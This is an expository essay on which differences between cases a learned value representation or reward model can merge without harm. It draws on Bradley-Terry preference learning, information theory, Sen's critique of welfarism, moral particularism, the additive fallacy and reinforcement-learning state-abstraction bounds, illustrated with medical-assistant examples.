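# Which distinctions a learned value representation can safely discard

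## Preference data, learned values and merged cases

A learned value representation is the internal code that a trained system assigns to a situation or an answer and uses to compute how good it is. Developers need such representations because nobody can write down a rule that scores most of what they want from an AI system. A program that plays Go gets its score from the game, but a language model that answers questions has no equivalent. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem whose reward function is missing, so developers have to build one from data. Usually, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and a system uses many such choices to estimate how good answers are.

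A system that learns values from preference data cannot preserve every difference between cases, so it treats some different cases as the same. This is mostly harmless and often helpful, since the value of medical advice should not depend on whether it uses British or American spelling. But two answers can also look alike and differ in something a patient's life depends on. Deciding which differences the system can safely discard requires an account of how it learns values.

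### From comparisons to scores

A preference comparison is a record that a person preferred one of two options. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually collect these comparisons for language models. They first train the model further on examples of good answers, then give it prompts and have it write two answers to each. Human labellers mark the answer they prefer. Comparisons are easier to give than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer.

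A reward model is a model trained on preference comparisons to give each answer a score. To get from picks to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to picks. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

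Training uses this formula to fit the scores to people's recorded choices. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the person's choice, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The program then adjusts the model to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence therefore hardly change it.

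The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues sort reward functions into classes whose members differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so all members of a class predict the same choices. A score of −10 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

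The size of the gap in value between two answers is much harder to learn than its direction. Zhao gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records the preference, but not how much the caution was worth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap affects only how often raters choose the lower-valued answer, and for large gaps they almost never do. With a gap of 5, they choose it about once in 150 comparisons; with a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. A hundred comparisons at a gap of 5 have an even chance of including no such choices, in which case the data look the same as they would at a gap of 10. Comparisons with answers of middling quality help, because the smaller gaps can be added together, but preference data are still a poor way to measure how bad a very bad answer is.

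*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people's preferences: they are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, only the gap between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of each other. Real data often violate these assumptions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, using a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. More data do not remove the remaining mismatch. In their synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 0.028 on average when the assumptions held and by 0.066 when they failed.

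Suppose raters compare each pair of answers a, b and c equally often, and prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so the scores lose the cyclic pattern in the raters' choices.

### Codes and groups

Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers build the usual kind of reward model by adding one linear layer on top of a language model's final layer. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, z. The added layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and sums the results, so the score is r = w · z, where w is the list of weights. The list z is the code, and the score can depend on the answer only through z.

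A value representation is a map f from cases to codes, where a case is a situation or, for a chatbot, a prompt together with an answer. Another function g turns the code into a score. Merging two cases means giving them the same code, so f divides the cases into non-overlapping groups, one for each code it uses. If f(c) = f(d), then g(f(c)) = g(f(d)) for every possible g, so nothing computed from the code can treat c and d differently.

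*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives an example of a code that assigns four symbols the binary words 10, 10, 11 and 0. Anyone who receives 10 cannot tell which of the first two symbols the sender meant, so the code is faulty for transmitting messages exactly. A value representation has a different purpose, and merging two cases in it may be either a fault or desirable.

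In a real network the codes are lists of several thousand numbers, and two different texts will rarely get exactly the same list, but nearly identical codes have almost the same effect as identical ones. The gap between two scores is at most the length of w times the distance between the two codes. If that product is 0.04, the model predicts at most a 51 to 49 preference, which is negligible for most purposes. Two codes that are far apart can also get equal scores if they differ only in directions to which w gives no weight. In that case the score loses the distinction, but another function of the same code could still recover it.

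Pukdee and colleagues tested how the choice of comparisons affects a reward model. They kept the internal vectors of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fixed and trained only the linear layer, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets in turn. On a common test set, the four resulting reward models ranked between 74% and 82% of pairs correctly. Because the vectors were the same throughout, the differences came from the comparisons. The model trained on data from the same source as the test set did best. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets did worst, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to the test set consisting mostly of general requests. This fits Zhao's remark that how developers choose the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

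*RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a score, from generative ones, which write a judgment in words. Other methods, such as the one Rafailov and colleagues introduced, have no separate reward model and use the language model's own probabilities as the score. The definition of merging also applies to generative reward models and to these methods. If two answers put the network into the same internal state, it will treat them alike, whatever form its output takes.

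### Four answers from a medical assistant

Suppose patients ask a medical assistant whether they can take a new drug with one they already use. For these patients the combination is fatal, and the assistant gives four kinds of answers.

| Answer | Description | Frequency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and clear | 0.3 | 4 |
| B | correct but long-winded | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | unhelpful but harmless | 0.399 | 0 |
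| D | looks like C, but omits a fatal drug interaction | 0.001 | −10 |

Answer C makes some general remarks about medicines and tells the patient to take nothing new until a pharmacist has checked it. Answer D makes the same remarks but leaves out that advice and does not mention the interaction. The values are stipulated, on the same scale as the scores above.

Omissions of this sort are common in practice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on cases drawn from real consultations between physicians and specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Those rates are far above the one in a thousand in the table, which deliberately makes D rare so that the high-stakes case is an infrequent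 one. Treating C as harmless is also an idealisation, since doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the benchmark's cases.

D could also realistically be mistaken for C. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had two AI graders score answers to medical questions for harm by omission. One followed a detailed protocol written by a physician and found such harm in 551 of the answers that both graders scored. The other used a simpler rubric and recorded no such harm in 477 of those 551 (86.6%). Two physicians who applied the simpler rubric to a sample of 100 answers agreed with the second grader about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the rubric is at fault and that a better grader using it would miss the same things. The scenarios deliberately set caution against helpfulness, so the figure is not a rate for everyday medical questions, but it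 does show that competent graders can read an answer with a harmful omission and record no harm.

### Measuring what a code keeps

Information theory measures how much a code keeps in bits. The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about which case will occur:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1 / p(x))

Bédard derives entropy as a lower bound on the average number of binary digits needed to report the outcome. For the four answers, A and B contribute 0.521 bits each, C contributes 0.529 and D contributes 0.010, for a total of 1.58 bits. Four equally likely answers would give 2 bits. The calculation doesn't use the last column of the table, so D would still contribute 0.010 bits if it saved the patient's life.

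Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another, that is, the entropy of X minus the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

When a rater compares two answers shown in random order, there is initially one bit of uncertainty about which position holds the better answer. If the rater picks the better answer nine times out of ten, the uncertainty left after the pick is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the pick supplies 0.53 bits. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice between A and B, which are one point apart, supplies only 0.16 bits. A choice between C and D, which are ten points apart, would supply almost a full bit if the rater notices the omission. If the rater overlooks it, the two answers seem the same, so the rater chooses at random and the pick supplies no information.

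How much information survives a series of steps is the subject of the data-processing inequality. Let X be the case, Z its code and R anything computed from the code without another look at the case, such as a score. Then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; Z)

Bédard's proof expands the information that Z and R together hold about X in two ways, as I(X; Z) + I(X; R | Z) and as I(X; R) + I(X; Z | R). The term I(X; R | Z) is zero because, once the code Z is known, the score R adds no information about the case X. The term I(X; Z | R) cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) is at least as large as I(X; R). The same inequality holds for any particular fact about the case, such as whether the answer leaves out the interaction.

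Later steps therefore cannot restore what the code has lost unless they have access to the original answer. A larger scoring layer, or a more careful decision rule applied to the score, still works from Z. A pharmacist who reads the original answer is not limited in this way, and neither is a second model that encodes the answer with its own code.

If the medical assistant's reward model has only three codes and uses all of them, exactly one of the six possible pairs of answers has to share a code. Merging A with B loses a one-point difference that affects 60% of all answers. Merging C with D loses a ten-point difference, but the two answers look nearly identical, and one of them appears only once in a thousand times. Which pair should share a code depends on how bad each merger would be, and nobody can work that out before deciding which differences between answers should count.

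## What makes a difference between two cases morally relevant

The table for the medical assistant stipulated how good each answer was. Real cases have no such ratings, and people who would rate the answers differently will also disagree about which differences a code should keep. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared moral principles by which information about a case each one requires and which it leaves out.

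### Principles as limits on information

Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, observes that any principle of choice uses some kinds of information and keeps others from having a direct effect. Under majority rule, for example, votes are counted, but how rich the voters are and how much they care have no direct effect on the result (Sen 2011, *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*). If 60 people would mildly like a car park and 40 badly need a clinic on the same site, the car park wins, just as it would if the 40 hardly cared.

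Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, expresses the exclusion as an invariance requirement. Write I(x) for the information about case x that a principle admits, and V(x) for the value it gives to x. Then

if I(x) = I(y), then V(x) = V(y).

This is the definition of merging again, with I as the map from cases to codes. Using a value representation therefore assumes that the differences it drops do not matter morally, even if its developers never thought about them. Sen remarks that moral principles also tend to imply informational constraints that nobody states. Kant's demand that people judge similar cases similarly is easy to accept until somebody has to say which cases are similar, because it constrains judgments only by excluding some differences as irrelevant.

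### Welfarism and the torture case

Welfarism holds that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it, meaning how well off they are. For a welfarist, I(x) is the list of utilities in x. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) treats utilitarianism as the special case that keeps only the sum of these utilities. Leximin, another special case, ranks states by the utility of their worst-off person and breaks ties by that of the next worst-off.

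Take three states with two people each, whose utilities are (10, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The sums are 11, 5 and 5, so a utilitarian prefers the first state and is indifferent between the other two. Leximin ranks (3, 2) above both of the others. The worse-off person gains one point in each comparison, and the ranking is the same whether the better-off person loses seven points or one. Sen objects to utilitarianism because it ignores how badly off someone already is, and to leximin because it ignores how much anyone gains or loses.

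A mixture of the two would still be welfarist. Sen's objection to welfarism itself uses pairs of states in which each person has the same utility in both, but only one state involves torture.

| State | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is hungry and Bob has more food than he needs | 3 | 10 |
| The government moves some of Bob's food to Ann | 6 | 8 |
| The food stays where it was, but Ann, a sadist, tortures Bob | 6 | 8 |

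A welfarist has to value the last two states equally, so a welfarist who thinks that moving the food improves on the first state must also think that the torture does. A code that contains only utilities represents the last two states identically.

Consequentialists, who hold that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, can accept this objection. The torture is part of what happens in the third state, so they can count it as a consequence. *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen, 1979) criticises utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

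One can reject welfarism without thinking that Ann's pleasure in cruelty is worthless. In *Equality of What?*, Sen notes that welfarism fails even if such a pleasure counts for only somewhat less than an equally intense pleasure from eating, because then the source of the pleasure matters as well as its size. Some moral claims do not concern well-being at all. A woman may demand the same pay as the men beside her simply because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would make her less happy than they are.

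Recording resources instead of utilities merges a different set of cases. John Rawls judged people's advantages by "primary goods", such as liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. On that measure, a disabled person and a healthy person with the same goods are equally well off, though the disabled person needs much more to live the same life. Their utilities would often differ, but Sen imagines a disabled person whose cheerful temperament brings his utility up to everyone else's. A code that recorded both goods and utilities would still merge him with a healthy person with the same goods.

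### Ng's defence

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng shares the intuition about torture but denies that it counts against welfarism. In *Welfarism*, Ng (1981) classes the ban on torture as a non-basic value judgment, one that people rightly hold because of its long-run effects on welfare. A society that lets Ann torture Bob will probably make other people crueller and more afraid. The figures 6 and 8 omit those effects, and if they were included, the two states would no longer match.

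Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, suspects that most objections to welfarism mistake useful rules for basic values in this way. He also offers a positive argument in three steps:

1. In a world that never contains conscious beings, nothing matters morally.
2. The same is true of a world whose conscious beings can never feel happy or unhappy.
3. So whatever matters in our world matters ultimately because of its effects on such feelings.

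For the second step, Ng imagines people who perceive things but feel nothing and remember no other life, and asks what could make lying wrong among them. His argument for the third step is weaker. He argues that if something could matter apart from feelings in our world, it could also matter in the world without them, because he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. But the capacity to suffer might be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that matters. One can hold that torture wrongs Bob in a way his loss of utility does not capture, while accepting that a being that cannot suffer cannot be tortured.

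The stipulated case remains difficult for Ng too. A critic can say that 6 and 8 already include every long-run effect, and Ng insists that ultimate principles must hold in all conceivable circumstances, however unlikely. He then has to accept that the two states are equally good. Moore and Crisp (1996) defend welfarism in *Welfarism in moral theory*, arguing that Sen's criticisms fail, along with those of several others.

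The two sides of this dispute would give different advice about designing a value representation only if it already contained complete and accurate utilities. No system observes everyone's utilities, let alone the effects of an act on people's attitudes decades later. Whether an act involves torture is very good evidence about those effects, so a welfarist also has reason to keep that distinction.

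### Whether a fixed list of features is enough

Jonathan Dancy's work suggests that no list of morally relevant features, such as harm, consent and broken promises, would let a developer safely drop everything else. Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, which in its usual form holds that sound moral judgment does not depend on principles. His main argument rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another or be irrelevant to it.

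The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The appearance now supports a different conclusion, rather than merely being outweighed by a stronger reason. Reasons for action can vary too. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against the law.

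The next premise is that moral reasons work like other reasons. Nobody can say with confidence what separates moral reasons from the rest, so it would be odd if they followed a logic of their own. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating because he is torturing a prisoner. Particularists conclude that moral thought cannot depend on principles, because principles require a feature to count the same way in every case.

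Some defenders of moral principles, called generalists, reply by building the exceptions into the reason. A promise made under threat may give no reason to keep it, so the full reason would be that I promised, that nobody forced me and that the act is not immoral. Particularists answer that the absence of a threat is an enabler, a condition that lets the promise count as a reason, and is not itself a reason to do what I promised. Roger Crisp instead looks for a core of features that always count the same way morally, such as honesty and generosity. As a counterexample to that kind of view, particularists argue that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this gives us no reason to do it.

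The most damaging reply accepts holism but denies that anything about principles follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes this reply to Pekka Väyrynen and to Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. The way reasons vary with context may itself follow rules. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This is a principle, and it makes the importance of happiness depend on context. Dancy replies that under holism such principles would be "cosmic accidents", but whether they are depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle.

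A value representation doesn't need to settle whether the absence of a threat is part of the reason to keep a promise or only enables it. Either way, a representation that drops it gives forced and free promises the same value. The list of what to keep must therefore include the conditions under which features count, and in practice it matters whether that list is finite. McKeever and Ridge argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of features, enablers and defeaters (conditions that cancel a reason) determined the answer. Mark Schroeder objects that they assume too much about how far people's good judgment extends. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so a representation that kept everything would keep enough, but this doesn't help decide what to drop.

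### The additive fallacy

One way to test whether a feature belongs on the list is to vary it alone and see whether the verdict changes. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a famous test of this kind by James Rachels. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by until he is dead. The argument then runs as follows:

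1. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. What the two men do is equally bad.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die contributes nothing in this pair.
4. A feature that contributes nothing in one pair contributes nothing in any pair.
5. So a doctor who kills a dying patient does nothing worse, on that account, than one who lets the patient die.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, gave the mistake in arguments of this form its name. The trouble lies in premise 4, which assumes that features make separate contributions and that these add up. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, writes the assumption out. Each feature i has a value xᵢ of 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and a fixed weight wᵢ. The verdict depends on the sum

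w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding the first feature changes this sum by 2w₁ whatever the other features are. If the change is zero in one case, w₁ is zero and the feature never matters. But the function from features to verdicts need not be a sum. Each of Rachels's two men wants his cousin dead, and perhaps with a motive that bad it makes no difference whether he kills the cousin or lets him die. Whether one kills or lets die could still make a difference for a doctor who acts out of mercy.

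Consent and harm provide a simple numerical example. Most things hospital staff do to patients are harmless, such as taking a temperature, and formally asking for consent just wastes a little time. A few, such as amputating a leg, do serious harm even when medically justified. The values below are stipulated, and the example assumes that staff obtain consent half the time for each kind of act.

| | With consent | Without consent |
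|---|---|---|
| Harmless act (90% of acts) | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful act (10% of acts) | 1 | −8 |

The average value with consent is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Without consent it is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.9. Consent makes no difference on average, but it raises the value of a harmful act from −8 to 1. If consent were dropped because the averages match, the representation would treat an amputation the patient agreed to like one the patient refused.

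A score that adds separate contributions from consent and harm cannot fix this. The additive score with the smallest squared error gives consent a weight of zero, so it assigns 2.5 to every harmless act and −3.5 to every harmful one. No additive score can even rank the four cases correctly, because the weight on consent would have to be positive for harmful acts and negative for harmless ones. The linear scoring layer of an ordinary reward model has the same limitation if the model's code represents consent and harm only as separate features.

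Adding a third feature to the code, harm without consent, restores additivity. The value is then 3, minus 1 for a request for consent, minus 1 for harm, and minus a further 10 for harm without consent. Defenders of additivity make essentially this move. Keeling describes a bomb that explodes only if exactly one of two switches is flipped, so each villain who reaches a switch is a reason to panic only if the other villain fails. No pair of fixed weights fits this pattern. Defenders reply that the ultimate reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that only ultimate reasons need to add up. Keeling finds this reply reasonable for this case, but he then raises a different problem for the additive model.

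Brown takes the defence further by correcting the naive rule that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. The naive rule counts overlapping parts twice. If Y is replaced with X, the value of X equals twice itself, so everything has a value of zero. The corrected rule adds the value of X to the value of "not-X or Y", which is the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X. It allows, for instance, the view that happiness makes things better in a virtuous person and worse in a vicious one. But it places almost no limits on how anyone values whole cases, so it does not support premise 4, and a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in another.

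So it is safer to test whole cases for merging than to test features one at a time. Brown's paper also has a useful equivalence relation for this, which holds between two possible worlds when they differ only in ways that do not affect their value. An ideal value representation would merge two cases exactly when this relation holds between them.

### Several theories at once

Which differences between two cases are morally relevant depends on the moral theory, and few people are certain which theory is right. A cautious rule is to merge two cases only if every theory under consideration permits it, which means keeping any distinction that matters under at least one of them.

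We can compare the last two states in Ann and Bob's table with a third, in which both have a utility of 7 and nobody tortures anyone. A utilitarian would merge all three, because the utilities in each sum to 14. Leximin separates only the equal state from the others, and a theory on which all that matters is whether anyone is tortured separates only the state with torture. Each theory alone needs at most two codes, but a representation that is safe for all of them needs three, because for every pair of states, at least one theory rules out merging them.

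The number of codes can grow quickly as theories are added. Ten theories that each sort cases by one yes-or-no question can divide them into as many as 1,024 groups. The number of bits grows more slowly, since ten such answers take at most ten bits. The rule also protects only against errors recognized under at least one theory on the list. If the list had one theory based on utilities and one based on primary goods, the rule would still not cover the case of Sen's cheerful disabled man. The rule addresses uncertainty about theories, not disagreement among the people whose choices make up the data.

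The rule may leave almost nothing to discard, because nearly any difference matters on a theory that somebody holds, and holism allows almost any feature to matter in some context. British or American spelling is irrelevant to advice about drugs, but it matters when a child asks for help with a spelling test. A code can drop spelling in the first case and keep it in the second, provided it keeps the context. The medical assistant is a harder case. Even a single theory that assigns its answers the values in the table rules out every merger, but with three codes one merger is unavoidable.

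*Bounded Morality*, a workshop paper from January 2026, starts from that kind of necessity. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, model a moral problem as a network of people or groups who affect one another. A system with limited resources chooses how many of them, and how many links between them, to represent separately. They call this number breadth, b. It also chooses how many steps ahead to follow the consequences of an act, which they call depth, H. Members of a merged group must all get the same treatment. The simplest version of their cost model requires

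αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where B is the budget, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 120, a system that represents 10 people and links can look 11 steps ahead. With 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2. A distinction that some theory asks for can therefore make the system worse at foreseeing harms that every theory cares about.

The worked example shows that planning too few steps ahead and merging distinct cases can each cause a loss. An online community contains two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". The moderators can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Over two steps, sanctioning all three has the higher value, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over an unlimited future, resentment makes it the worse choice, at −0.955 against −0.634, so planning only two steps ahead loses about 0.32. A system that merges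 the connector with the extremists cannot sanction the extremists alone, and it loses the same 0.32 however far ahead it plans.

This is a toy model with a formula for resource use chosen for convenience, but its main point, that keeping a distinction uses resources that could do something else, holds for any system with fixed resources. The model is less helpful for deciding which theory's distinctions to give up, because Kanwal and colleagues measure losses against one fixed moral objective and assume that the system knows it. Under moral uncertainty, the objective is part of what is in doubt. They also offer what they call caricatures of the major ethical theories, presenting them as ways of allocating limited resources. In these caricatures, utilitarianism represents many people and adds up their welfare, while rule-based ethics saves effort by ruling out some acts in advance. A Kantian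 would object, much as a critic of Ng would, that this treats a basic principle as a way to save effort.

Limited resources therefore justify dropping the requirement that every merger be acceptable under every moral theory, but mergers that fail this requirement can still do harm. How much harm a merger does depends partly on whether it ever changes what the system decides.

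## When merging cases leaves decisions unchanged

A merger does no practical harm if the system would have made the same decisions without it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to choose actions that earn the most reward over time, have worked out when this holds. They usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, which are the cases, and actions a. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to each next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the best choices from then on:

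Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Here V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s.

### Three strengths of safe merger

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier methods of merging states into five types. Three of them mark the main steps from the strictest to the loosest:

- Full-consequence merging lets two states share a code only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.
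- Action-value merging requires only that every action has the same value Q* in both states.
- Best-action merging requires only that the same action is best in both.

Suppose a hospital's assistant answers patients who want to combine two drugs. It can refer them to the pharmacist on duty, tell them to take both drugs, or tell them to skip the new one. The values below are hypothetical.

| What taking both drugs would do | Refer | Take both | Skip new drug |
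|---|---|---|---|
| Mild itching; patient uses British spelling | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild itching; patient uses American spelling | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Even chance of no reaction (4) or a bad rash (0) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Death | 4 | −10 | 1 |

Full-consequence merging can discard the spelling, so it needs three codes. Action-value merging also groups the patient whose reaction is uncertain with the two who would itch, because the average is 2 in each case. It therefore needs two codes. Best-action merging needs only one code because referring the patient is always best.

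That single code works only while the pharmacist is there. Once the pharmacist goes home, the assistant should tell the first three patients to take both drugs and the fourth to skip the new one, but it has to give all four the same advice because they share a code. If the fatal combination accounts for one question in a thousand, "take both" has an average value of 1.99 and "skip" has a value of 1, so an assistant that maximises the average will tell everyone to take both. Action-value merging avoids this mistake because it keeps the fatal case separate.

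Action-value merging can also fail when the goal changes. If the hospital decides that a bad rash is worth −6 instead of 0, taking both drugs is worth −1 on average to the patient with the uncertain reaction and still 2 to those who would itch. With the pharmacist away, these patients now need different advice, and only full-consequence merging has kept them separate. Even full-consequence merging, the strictest type, depends on the goal because its definition includes the rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards and equal futures can share a code, but their rewards may differ under a later goal.

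Action values can also change when an action becomes unavailable at a later step, because Q* is calculated assuming the best available choices from then on. Full-consequence merging remains valid as long as the action becomes unavailable in all the states in a group together.

Full-consequence merging is also called bisimulation, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes. Its definition looks circular, because whether two states belong in the same group depends on which groups their actions lead to. An algorithm can avoid this circularity by first grouping states that have equal rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching the various groups, and repeats this until no more splits are needed.

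### Why the same best action may not be enough

Merging states that share a best action can lead to worse decisions even if every action stays available and the goal never changes. Suppose a system has to choose between two medical treatments, and the best next step after either one is an operation. Treatment X loses 1 point and makes the operation worth 10, for a total of 9, while treatment Y loses nothing and makes the operation worth 2. If the two later states share a code and the system gives that code their average value of 6, X appears to be worth 5 and Y 6, so the system chooses Y and gets 7 fewer points than it would have with X.

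Li and colleagues proved that this can happen only with the loosest of their five types. Under the other four, the best policy for the merged problem (its best rule for choosing an action in each state) is also best for the original one, as Abel (2020) restates in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. One of those four types lies between action-value and best-action merging, and requires merged states to share both their best action and its value. This would keep the two operations apart while still merging all four patients in the table.

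Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compared these types in a family of small grid worlds. Each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The system can use a move to change the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, or to advance the counter, with a fixed penalty. Action-value merging kept both positions and the colour. Merging states that share a best action and its value kept only the two positions, because the colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never worth taking. Best-action merging kept only the horizontal position, but standard planning on the merged states gave a worse policy in new worlds of the same family.

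The best policy may still be available under best-action merging. In the two-treatment example, following the rule "choose X, then operate" never requires telling the later states apart. But a planner working from averaged values will not find this policy. Walsh and colleagues point out that methods that search directly among policies, without estimating values, may still succeed.

### Nearly equal cases over long horizons

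Exact equality is rare outside small examples, so a practical system has to merge cases that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on what this can cost. If merged states never differ by more than ε in the value of any action, then for every state s

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

V*(s) is again the best value the system could achieve from state s, and π is the best policy in the merged problem. V^π(s) is the value π achieves from s in the original problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ).

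The proof has three steps. Merging replaces the action values of a group with their averages, which introduces an error of up to ε. These errors also affect the values of earlier states, and with discounting they add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The system picks the action that looks best, but it may have overrated that action and underrated the best one by this amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The system can make such a mistake at every time step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

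For ε = 0.01 the limit works out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

A horizon ten times as long raises the highest possible value tenfold and the limit on the loss a hundredfold. At γ = 0.99, the limit exceeds the most the system could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the highest possible value at that discount factor would require merged states to differ by no more than 0.00005 in the value of any action.

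These figures describe the worst case, and real losses can be much smaller. In Abel's experiments on benchmark problems, a larger ε always gave fewer codes and a larger loss, but how fast the loss grew depended on the task. The bound has the advantage of accounting for even the rarest states, because ε is the largest difference for any action in any merged pair. Merging the patient at risk of death with the others would make ε 12 points on the table's scale, even if such patients were one in a million.

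Small errors about where actions lead can cost more than equally small errors about immediate rewards. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound for approximate full-consequence merging that separates the two. With rewards of at most 1, the loss is at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_P / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward and ε_P the largest total difference in the probabilities of reaching each group. If both are 0.01, the reward term is 0.2 and the transition term 0.9 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 they are 2 and 99. A code for judging long-term plans therefore has to be especially accurate about consequences.

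Merging states whose values differ by at most ε also doesn't define groups by itself. With ε = 0.01, a state worth 4.00 can share a code with one worth 3.99, and that one with a state worth 3.98, but the first and last are too far apart to share a code. Abel solves this by rounding every action value up to a multiple of some width d and merging states whose rounded values all match. The groups are then well defined and the loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ)², but two almost identical states on either side of a boundary get different codes.

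Preference data create a further problem for merging by value, because they leave the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. Two situations can therefore produce the same choice probabilities even though the possible outcomes in one are all far worse, and a planner needs that difference to decide which situation to aim for. Abel and colleagues give a bound for merging states with similar choice probabilities, calculated with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options. But they must also assume that the formula's denominators are nearly equal, which excludes large differences in overall level.

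These guarantees hold for a code shown to satisfy the conditions. Most methods of merging states lack the theoretical tools to prove that merging preserves the best policy, especially when the merger is learned, according to *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

### Keeping what a given set of policies and values needs

Instead of merging cases, a system can simplify its model of what actions do. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, build on a principle called value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced. Take a policy π and a function V that assigns a value to each state. One step of planning calculates, for each state,

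the expected value of R(s, a) + V(s′),

where π chooses the action a and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every state and every pairing of a policy with a value function.

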